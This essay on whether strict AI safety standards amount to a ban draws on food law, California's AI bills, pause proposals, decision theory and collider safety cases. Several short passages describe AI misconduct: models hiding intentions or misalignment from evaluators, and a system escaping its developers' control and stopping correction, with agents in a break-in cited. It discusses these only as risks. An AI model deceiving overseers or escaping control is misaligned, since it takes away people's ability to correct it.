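*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposed that a coalition led by the United States and China forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free. People could keep using existing AI, although some models already released had exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4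 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, partly because better algorithms get more out of the same computing. They would also restrict some research on algorithms, and they acknowledge that the plan gives up beneficial AI.

A ban on superintelligence would not have to end the use of AI, but one strict enough to satisfy MIRI would stop companies from training new models as large as some they have already released.

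### The Delaney Clause

In 1958, the United States Congress wrote something close to a zero-risk standard into food law. The Delaney Clause forbade the FDA to approve any food additive found to cause cancer in humans or animals, regardless of the dose or the benefits. But manufacturers didn't have to prove that an additive could never cause cancer, so most additives passed.

Chemists at the time could typically detect substances in food at about one part per million. Within a few decades they could detect many at parts per billion, and some at parts per trillion. Meanwhile, toxicologists tested far more chemicals on rats and mice at high doses, and found more that caused tumours. The clause therefore applied to more and more substances, although its wording stayed the same.

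In 1977 the FDA moved to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because rats that ate huge amounts of it had developed bladder tumours. Dieters and diabetics protested, and within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a process that doesn't occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

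The FDA also tried to make an exception for trivial risks. It wanted to approve two cosmetic dyes covered by a matching clause for colourings, and estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at one in nine million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. If all 240 million Americans had used the safer dye all their lives, the chance of a single extra case would have been about one in 80. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the law allowed no such exception.

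Regulators could weigh risks against benefits for pesticide residues on raw food, but residues that became concentrated in processed food counted as additives and so fell under the Delaney Clause's ban on carcinogens. A National Research Council committee warned in 1987 that this could keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while farmers went on using an older and more dangerous one. In 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause through the Food Quality Protection Act, which instead requires "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". For cancer, regulators have generally taken this to mean a lifetime risk of up to about one in a million.

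The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval for the dye Red No. 3 in food, while noting that the dye causes cancer in male rats through a process that does not occur in humans.

This history partly supports the optimists. The rule banned substances that were almost certainly harmless, and it may have kept some worse ones in use. But it banned only particular substances, most of which had substitutes, and never came close to banning processed food. Congress intervened when the rule would have banned a substance that people badly wanted and couldn't easily replace.

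### California's retreat from "reasonable assurance"

Legislators in California softened a safety standard for AI several times in one year. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered the largest AI models and concerned "critical harms", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. In the first version, developers could avoid most of its duties if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. A later version required "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of such harms. In August, after criticism from Anthropic and others, Wiener changed this to "reasonable care".

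A requirement to "reasonably" exclude a possibility is close to the no-failure-route standard, though the word "reasonably" weakens it considerably. Assurance is a claim about the result, whereas reasonable care, the duty a driver owes to pedestrians, concerns conduct, so a developer could take reasonable care and still cause a disaster.

A commentary from LawAI, a think tank for law and AI, criticised the assurance standard for a different reason. It warned that laboratories would look for steps that would keep the state from proving a violation, instead of asking what would make their systems safe. It recommended strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. If AI does more good than harm, building it should still be profitable under this rule. Strict liability avoids the problem in premise 3 because it doesn't forbid anything. But nobody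 could sue after human extinction, and a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt any company long before it had paid for the damage.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed even the softened bill in September 2024, though he did not call the standard impossible to meet. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict rules to large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

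A year later he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which sets no required level of safety. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. A company with a weak framework can comply by describing it honestly and following it. Wasil's critic had predicted that a loose rule would turn into paperwork, and in California it largely did. The paperwork is still useful because outsiders can read it and object.

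### Whether today's models would pass

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, gives some idea of how current AI would do under a softer standard. The company argued that its models were "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed, but it didn't try to prove them safe.

METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models in use in July 2026 was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though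 it removed nothing.

The same models would therefore pass a rule that requires a low risk on the best available estimate, but fail one that requires confidence that they are not misaligned. So a softer standard isn't automatically a ban, at least for now. But in judging the risk low for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues relied mostly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A superintelligence, by definition, can't pass because of limited capabilities. A developer could get its licence renewed for years because its models were too weak to do much harm, and then lose its best argument as they improved.

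That may happen fairly soon. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The founder of Resolution, a new safety non-profit, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026 that the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

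Companies can also respond to a standard they can't meet by dropping it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind, a pledge quoted by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping alone would not make the world safer while less careful developers continued. Premise 3 leaves out this possibility. A standard that nobody can meet becomes a ban only if someone enforces it, and a company can rewrite its own promises. Anthropic's argument has some force, but it is a better argument for a rule that binds every company than for having no rule.

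### Pauses that might never end

Other optimists fear that governments would enforce a pause for too long. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end. Governments might write an indefinite ban into law. They might extend a temporary one, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became part of a plan to phase it out. Or they might keep tightening the rules until hardly anyone could comply, which Barnett thought had happened to nuclear power in the United States.

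Barnett expected a demand for proof of safety to have the same effect on AI. Many people's main worry is that an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubted that developers could prove their systems safe within decades, "or perhaps even centuries", without a breakthrough in understanding what happens inside models.

A pause could also become harder to lift the longer it lasted. Chips would keep getting cheaper, so AI might improve very suddenly once the pause ended, and officials who foresaw this would have a reason to extend it. Cheaper chips would also make the pause harder to enforce. Barnett imagined a ban that raised the price of computer hardware by 1,000 percent. If prices halved every two to three years, as he estimated they had since 1945, they would return to their original level in seven to ten years. If better algorithms also halved the computing needed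 every nine months, a rate he cited from research on computer vision, the ban's effect on the cost of computing for AI would disappear in about two years. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

These fears conflict, since a ban that becomes so hard to enforce is unlikely to last for centuries. Barnett could answer that the ban would do a lot of damage before it collapsed. His examples also show that moratoriums can end without proof of safety. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them after a conference the following year agreed on precautions, even though nobody had shown that an engineered microbe could never escape.

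In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the Oxford philosopher preferred a moratorium to a pause because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium continues until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. He thinks nobody has yet shown that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has the right to build it. In his view, people who impose enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence, which are much less demanding than proof. But he also wants most of the world to have considered the decision seriously, and says it would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity were in favour.

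Barnett and Ord both discuss human cloning. Barnett cites it as a ban that governments may never lift. Ord considers it a success because most researchers have come to think cloning people is wrong and no longer want to do it. Both think societies can give up a technology for a very long time, but they disagree about whether giving up AI would be a loss. Ord admits that a moratorium could backfire, since developers might stockpile chips or advance to just below the limit, ready to race as soon as the moratorium was lifted. He hasn't decided exactly where the limit should be.

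Even supporters of a long moratorium often want it to end. A commenter in the forum discussion *Deconfusing pauses* favoured one lasting years or decades, "but only if we eventually lift it", because humanity would otherwise miss most of what it could achieve. The acceptable length depends heavily on whose interests count. Nick Bostrom once calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years.

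### Pessimists who accept the word

Some pessimists openly want a ban. Yampolskiy had already concluded that people should not build superintelligence at all. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technology, but argue that this technology is uniquely dangerous. Telling them that their standard amounts to a ban doesn't refute their position. A critic has to show that the ban would do more harm than good, and premise 3 doesn't help with that. The charge is fairer against someone who presents a ban as a modest safety rule, since voters might support the rule but oppose a ban.

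Sanders and Representative Greg Casar openly proposed a ban in September 2026. Their bill, which they summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has not become law. It would combine all three legal forms. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violations, and halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit their plans before development and need final approval before releasing a system to the public. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, though Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

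The ban on superintelligence is the plain "never" that Ball said he could have accepted, but the bill covers far more than superintelligence in the usual sense. It applies to any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The best current models arguably do that already, though they are well short of outperforming all humans at essentially everything.

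The bill also forbids systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Del Schlangen pointed out in Reason in November 2026 that one of these is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors had described today's models in their announcement as able to automate such research. By the sponsors' account, then, the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A developer might manage to train a model not to resist shutdown, but would find it much harder to build one that writes excellent software and can't speed up AI research.

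## Whether an unbounded loss justifies zero tolerance

Twenty years in prison for building a superintelligence is out of proportion if AI is just another risky technology. Supporters of such laws answer that AI is different because when a bridge collapse kills the people on it, others can learn to build a better one, whereas human extinction would leave no one to learn from the mistake. This is the main pessimist reply to premise 5, that AI does not differ from accepted technologies in a way that matters. An optimist can hardly deny that extinction would be worse than any bridge collapse, but can still ask whether it is so much worse that even a one-in-a-trillion chance is too high, as the no-failure-route standard requires.

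### The break-even probability

Suppose people can either build a superintelligence or hold back, and give holding back a value of zero. If they build it and all goes well, they gain a benefit B. If it goes wrong, they lose L. With a chance p of catastrophe, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − p)B − pL. Going ahead is the better bet when this is above zero, which means when

p < B/(B + L).

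The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It is 1/11, or about 9 percent, if the loss is ten times the benefit, just under 0.1 percent if the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, and just under one in a million if the loss is a million times the benefit. The tolerable risk shrinks as L grows, but it reaches zero only if L is infinite relative to B.

A very large but finite loss therefore supports a strict limit on risk, such as Russell's, but not a standard that allows no possible route to failure. Someone who thinks extinction would be a million times as bad as superintelligence would be good should reject superintelligence if it carried a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction, but accept it if the chance were one in a billion.

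Some people think bad outcomes deserve more weight than their expected value gives them. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for this, pessimism about unknown probabilities and extra concern for bad outcomes as such. Extra concern has the same effect as a larger loss. If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit and a cautious person gives it ten times the weight, the break-even probability falls from about one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. The break-even probability reaches zero only for someone who gives the good outcome no weight.

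Holding back also has dangers, which a value of zero leaves out. Suppose people who hold back face a chance q of extinction from something else, such as an engineered pandemic, that a well-behaved superintelligence would prevent. Holding back is then worth −qL, and the break-even probability rises to (B + qL)/(B + L). If L is a million times B and q is one in 1,000, the tolerable risk is about one in 1,000 rather than one in a million. As L grows without limit, the tolerable risk approaches q rather than zero. Even someone who cares only about avoiding extinction should build the AI if doing so lowers the total risk. A pessimist who puts p at 10 percent will say that no real project comes close to lowering the total risk.

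### When the benefit grows with the loss

People who call the loss from extinction enormous usually count future generations in it. But a long future might also go much better with superintelligence than without it, in which case the benefit B grows along with the loss L.

Let V be the value of the whole human future, so that extinction loses V. If a safe superintelligence would make that future a tenth better, the benefit B is V/10 and the break-even probability is 1/11, or about 9 percent. This probability does not depend on V, so it is the same whether the future contains a trillion people or a trillion times as many. An optimist can therefore accept a pessimist's estimate of the loss and still tolerate a considerable risk.

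This argument works only if holding back would lose the improvement forever. Suppose people could build a safe version 50 years later, and humanity would otherwise last 100 million years. Going ahead now gains at most about 50 good years and risks 100 million, so the break-even probability of extinction is about one in two million. Bostrom's figure of ten million years of justified delay depends on the same comparison between a short wait and a very long future. The size of the future therefore matters less to the dispute than whether caution would delay the benefits or permanently prevent them.

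### Ruin under repeated risk

AI companies face this choice repeatedly because they release new systems every few months. If each of n releases has the same independent chance p of ending humanity, the chance that humanity survives all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000, that chance is 99.99 percent for one release, 99 percent for 100, 37 percent for 10,000, and under 1 percent for 50,000.

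Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) rely on this arithmetic in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They define "ruin" as a loss nobody can recover from, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and can't keep playing. Someone who accepts a tiny risk of ruin because it is a one-off has the same reason to accept every later one. They concluded that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

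That conclusion is too strong. Ruin becomes certain only if the risks keep coming and don't shrink fast enough. If the first release has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the chances add up to 2 percent, so humanity has about a 98 percent chance of surviving every release. Pessimists expect each more capable system to be riskier, which would make the total rise quickly. In either case, the remedy is to cap the total risk. To keep the risk from 100 releases below 1 percent, a regulator would have to hold each one to about one in 10,000. Without a cap on the total, a company could stay under the limit for every release and still expose people to a large risk, much as the dam company could by reporting its two failure routes separately.

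Taleb and colleagues limited their principle to harm that could spread through a whole system and that nobody could reverse. For local harm, they recommended ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Where the principle applies, whoever proposes an activity must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They argued against waiting for evidence of ruin, because that evidence would arrive only with the ruin itself. In their view, officials should instead ask whether the harm could spread worldwide, which they can often judge from how things connect without estimating any probability. On this basis, Taleb and colleagues recommended severe limits on genetically modified crops, but considered the harm from nuclear energy more limited and better understood.

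AI fits this description of a systemic danger fairly well, since anyone can copy software and most of the world's computers are connected. That is a good reason to treat AI differently from bridges, but a weaker reason to set cost-benefit analysis aside, because doing so depends on the loss being infinite. Taleb and colleagues measured harm by adding up destruction for as long as it lasts. Since ruin lasts forever, they counted it as infinite, so no gain could outweigh even a tiny chance of it, because gains are "necessarily finite".

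Benefits can presumably last as long as harms. The eradication of smallpox saves lives every year and will for as long as there are people. If a harm counts as infinite because it never ends, a benefit that never ends should too. If the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years, as astronomers expect, both are finite, though very large, at least for people who stay on it.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

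The economist Martin Weitzman derived an infinite loss more carefully in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He began with the ordinary assumption that an extra dollar matters more to the poor. He valued an extra unit of consumption at c⁻ᵃ, where c is consumption as a fraction of today's and a measures aversion to risk. If a is 2, people reduced to a hundredth of today's consumption would value an extra dollar 10,000 times as much as people do now.

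He then let the logarithm of future consumption, y, vary around a known average. If y follows a normal distribution and economists know its spread, the probability of terrible outcomes falls so quickly as they get worse that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption stays finite. But economists have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, which can't rule out that it is much wider than it looks. When they average over all the possible spreads, they get a distribution with a "fat tail", in which extreme outcomes are far more likely than under a normal distribution.

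In the fat tail, the chance of a disaster falls only as a power of its size, measured by how far y drops. The value of an extra unit of consumption is e⁻ᵃʸ, which rises exponentially as y drops. This rise eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes the expected value finite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should sacrifice almost anything to have slightly more in the worst futures.

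Weitzman didn't take the unbounded loss literally. He set a floor under consumption, below which civilization ends, and derived it from how much people would pay to prevent that. If they value civilization at 100 times their present consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of today's level, and at 1,000 times it is about 0.1 percent. Any such floor makes the expected loss finite, but he showed in his dismal theorem that the loss grows without limit as the value placed on civilization increases. The results of a cost-benefit analysis can then depend mostly on that value, which nobody knows how to choose.

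In Weitzman's example, which values civilization at 1,000 times consumption and sets a equal to 2, society should pay up to 83 percent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe. The share in his model is 1,000q/(1 + 1,000q) for a chance of q, so for a chance of one in a million it is about 0.1 percent. People who accept Weitzman's figures should therefore make enormous but limited sacrifices to avoid a moderate risk of extinction, and small ones to avoid a tiny risk.

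William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, disputed the infinite expected loss in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He pointed out that the expected loss is infinite only if losses become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero and their probability shrinks too slowly to compensate. To show that the first assumption is unrealistic, he imagined an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumption, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 to the power of a million. He thought that societies accept a tiny chance of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

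He tested the second assumption on economic declines in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1 percent of the ten-year periods. Severe declines were fairly common, but the very worst were too rare to produce the infinity unless people were much more averse to risk than economists usually find. By his rule, *a* would have to be at least 4, twice the value Weitzman used.

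These data are weak evidence about extinction, because no country in them lost its entire population and every one had neighbours who could trade with it or send aid. Nordhaus's point about the asteroid is stronger. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered an earlier version of his criticism by pointing out that Nordhaus used the same formula for the value of consumption in all his own models. If the formula gives absurd results for extreme losses, Nordhaus's reassuring estimates also depend on an arbitrary choice. Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, but Weitzman correctly notes that removing it leaves open which finite number to use.

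Weitzman and Nordhaus both mentioned AI in passing. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible nightmares, though he thought climate change more worrying, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". Weitzman's dismal theorem adds less to the case against AI than its name suggests, because it concerns losses that can always get worse, whereas extinction is already at Weitzman's floor. With AI, the uncertainty is about how likely extinction is. Weitzman also asked whether his result would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and admitted he didn't know the full answer.

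### Choosing by the worst case

When people can't agree on a probability, they can use a decision rule that doesn't need one. Ball's and Tegmark's guesses about AI differ by a factor of thousands, and no experiment can settle which is closer to the truth. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discussed whether AI is a case in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Regulators in that position may be drawn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

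Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. If you choose B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Nearly everyone would choose B if they didn't know the odds. But if the chance of being shot were one in ten million, and B nearly always led to the slap, A might be better.

The philosopher John Rawls thought the maximin rule made sense only under three conditions: people have no reliable probabilities, they care very little about gains above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees, and the other choices have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle, which recommends avoiding the worst case when all three hold. He added that the threat has to be realistic.

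Extinction is an outcome that people can hardly accept, and the gap between Ball's guess and Tegmark's suggests that reliable probabilities are missing. Rawls's condition that people care little about further gains is harder to meet. A patient dying of a disease that AI might cure cares a lot about the gain. A healthy person who expects a good life without superintelligence may care much less, especially if caution only delays the benefits. Rawls's conditions can therefore hold for one person and fail for another who faces the same technology.

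Maximin has a further problem when both options could end in extinction. An AI might wipe people out, but so might a pandemic that the AI would have stopped. The worst outcomes are then equally bad, so the rule can't choose between the options, even if extinction is much more likely under one of them.

Regulators often know something about the risk, though, and Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when they can at least put bounds on what they don't know. Suppose they agree only that the chance of catastrophe is between 1 and 20 percent. If they think the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, the break-even probability is about 0.1 percent, and they should hold back because even a 1 percent chance is above it. If they think the loss is only as large as the benefit, the break-even probability is 50 percent, and they should go ahead because even a 20 percent chance is below it. They need a better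 estimate only if the break-even probability falls within their range, as it does when the loss is ten times the benefit and the break-even probability is about 9 percent.

Sunstein has also defended a milder rule. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. One reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss is. Another is that politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. For harms that are irreversible but poorly understood, Sunstein (2006) proposed in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that regulators buy an "option", meaning they pay something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. With AI, governments could register the largest data centres before deciding whether to halt anything.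 Registration costs far less than a ban, and an optimist who gives catastrophe a 1 percent chance might well support it.

### When caution forbids both choices

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson raised a more basic objection to a principle that forbids any activity that might lead to catastrophe, however small the chance. Banning the activity might also lead to catastrophe, because someone with enough imagination can connect almost any policy to a nuclear war. Manson compared the principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. That argument has a similar problem, since a different god might punish people for believing in the first one.

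Sunstein made the same complaint about strong precaution in general, and tried to explain why it nevertheless seems useful as a guide. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice the deaths a new technology might cause and overlook those it might prevent. They also tend to assume that nature is benign, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. These tendencies could make people too cautious about AI, but the last could equally make them too relaxed, because there is no past human extinction for them to remember.

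Philosophers have tried to repair the precautionary principle by excluding fanciful catastrophes. Gardiner required that threats be realistic. A version that Boyer-Kassem quotes in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* applies only if "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists" by which the activity could lead to a catastrophe. Daniel Steel added a consistency test, which bars anyone from using a version of the principle to support a measure that the same version would forbid. Others think one rule can't cover all sensible caution. *There is no core to precaution* argues that the varied practices of navigators match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does.

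The repairs deal well with the stranger cases. Nobody has described a plausible way for a new kind of bicycle to destroy civilization, so the principle permits it. Pessimists can describe how AI might do so. A system might pursue goals its developers didn't intend, escape their control and become powerful enough to stop anyone from correcting it. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents can already do a small part of this.

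But a moratorium could also plausibly lead to catastrophe. In his Time article, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. If two nuclear powers disagreed about whether a data centre was breaking the rules, enforcing the moratorium could start that war. Steel's test would then count against the moratorium as well as against the AI. A pessimist can reply that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, or that it is much less likely than a disaster caused by AI. Both replies are reasonable, but they compare the size and probability of two dangers, and the no-failure-route standard was meant to make such comparisons unnecessary.

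### Tiny chances of infinite loss

The main problem with treating extinction as infinitely bad, so that any chance of it is decisive, is what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger says he will destroy the universe unless you give him five dollars. You think he is almost certainly lying, but even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs five dollars, so you would have to pay him and everyone else who made the same threat. If a second stranger said he would destroy the universe if you did pay, both choices would have an infinite expected loss, and comparing expected losses wouldn't settle whether to pay.

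*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses a similar worry about dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely disprove that this would destroy the world. The paper answers that there is no plausible way for it to happen, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses cancel. This is a good answer for a finite loss, because a slight imbalance between two minute chances hardly matters. If the loss is infinite, even an imbalance in the thirtieth decimal place outweighs every other consideration.

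The same reasoning can be used to justify building superintelligence at once. An enthusiast could say that it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving people endless happiness, which would be infinitely good. Someone who lets a tiny chance of infinite loss settle the decision has no obvious reason to ignore a tiny chance of infinite gain.

Most pessimists don't need to appeal to an infinite loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is about a hundred times the break-even probability. Optimists may object that the 10 percent is guesswork. The same paper compares it to the judgement of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They had no large statistical trials to cite either, but somebody still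 had to decide whether to launch.

### What cosmic rays showed about colliders

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or a particle of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. CERN, the laboratory near Geneva that built the collider, asked a group of physicists to review the danger. A strong quantitative argument based on cosmic rays, which are particles from space, reassured most physicists.

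Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had hit the Earth since it formed. Each of the collider's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced about as many such collisions on Earth as 100,000 LHC programmes would.

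By the rule that applied to the dam software, 100,000 safe runs show with 95 percent confidence only that the risk of one run is below about three in 100,000. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a risk that high would have meant nearly 200,000 expected deaths. The physicists therefore also considered the Sun and other stars. The Sun has a much larger surface and has survived about a billion such programmes, and all the stars in the visible universe have together undergone about 10³¹.

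The comparison also had a gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while two beams that collide head-on could create something slow enough to stay. So the physicists turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes formed and could swallow the Earth quickly, they should have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can still see them.

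This was about as good as evidence of safety gets, but it didn't prove that nothing could go wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a member of the group, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord and colleagues had explained that no human argument is reliable enough to justify that figure.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

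Their point is that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. Suppose also that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possible flaw then contributes a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. This is nearly all of the total risk, which is about a thousand times the report's estimate.

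Mistakes of this kind do happen. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The safety case for an earlier American collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong somewhere. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. Anyone who asks about the risk must live on a planet that survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, but it could also be wrong.

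For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. The chance of disaster then had to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments as good as the physicists' safety argument contained a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. A physicist could fairly answer that nobody had justified a higher one either, and that a mistake in a safety report doesn't make the collider any more dangerous. They disagree about the chance of disaster given a flaw, which neither side can measure.

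Even so, Ord and colleagues accepted a small remaining chance of error. They praised the work on black holes because it combined three separate arguments, all of which would have to fail for the danger to be real. Most theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, the black hole would probably keep an electric charge, and then the Earth would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays. If that is also wrong, the survival of dense stars limits how fast it could grow.

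An AI developer who claimed a one-in-a-billion risk from superintelligence would face the same difficulty, probably in a worse form, because the science of AI is much less settled than particle physics. No single argument is likely to be reliable enough to show that a system meets Russell's ceiling. But the formula applies to confident pessimists too. Suppose an argument implies a 99.9 percent chance of extinction but has a one-in-five chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 10 percent. The overall chance of extinction is then about 82 percent, which is still dreadful, but the chance of survival is about 18 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

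### Whether nature has tested anything like AI

Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, while Weitzman, who took catastrophic risks seriously, considered the crops a minor danger. He argued that evolution had already tried countless combinations of genes over millions of years, and that few artificial ones would outcompete the survivors in the wild. Taleb and colleagues replied in effect that nature's experiments weren't comparable, because they had mostly stayed local, whereas people now spread the same engineered plant across the world.

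The arrival of humans is probably the nearest thing to such an experiment for AI, and it is not reassuring. Most of the large animals of Australia and the Americas died out after people reached those continents, though scientists still argue about how much of this was due to hunting and how much to the climate. But this is only one case, and the comparison is loose because people design AI systems, test them and decide when to release them, while the animals had no such control over humans.

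Astronomy doesn't help either, because the lack of any sign of a superintelligence around other stars might mean that such systems are harmless, that they destroy their makers and then do nothing detectable, or that nobody has ever built one. The cosmic-ray argument worked because physicists knew roughly how many collisions had taken place, but nobody knows how many civilizations have built a superintelligence, and the number may well be zero.

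More than a billion people use AI systems, and humanity has survived billions of conversations with them. An optimist can reasonably count this as evidence about the safety of today's models. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because every AI system so far has been less capable than a superintelligence. The safety case for the LHC didn't have this problem. Many cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC can produce, so the Earth had already survived harsher collisions than the ones people feared.

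## What strict and lenient standards cost in nuclear power, medicine and driving

Premise 4, that people are right to accept technologies that can fail, depends partly on what they would lose by refusing them. A regulator can err by approving something harmful or by withholding something beneficial, and airbags show how unequal the harm from these errors can be. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* cites estimates that inflating airbags had killed 320 people by 2009, while frontal airbags saved 50,457 American lives between 1975 and 2017. Under the no-failure-route standard, a regulator would have had to forbid airbags, which would have prevented the 320 deaths but lost about 158 times as many lives.

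When an airbag kills someone, an investigator can often show that it caused the death, and the family can sue. If a regulator had forbidden airbags, the 50,000 people they saved would have died. Nobody could have told which of the dead an airbag would have saved, so their families wouldn't have known to complain. Forgone benefits, the good a technology would have done if nobody had delayed or forbidden it, are visible only when someone compares the actual world with a hypothetical one.

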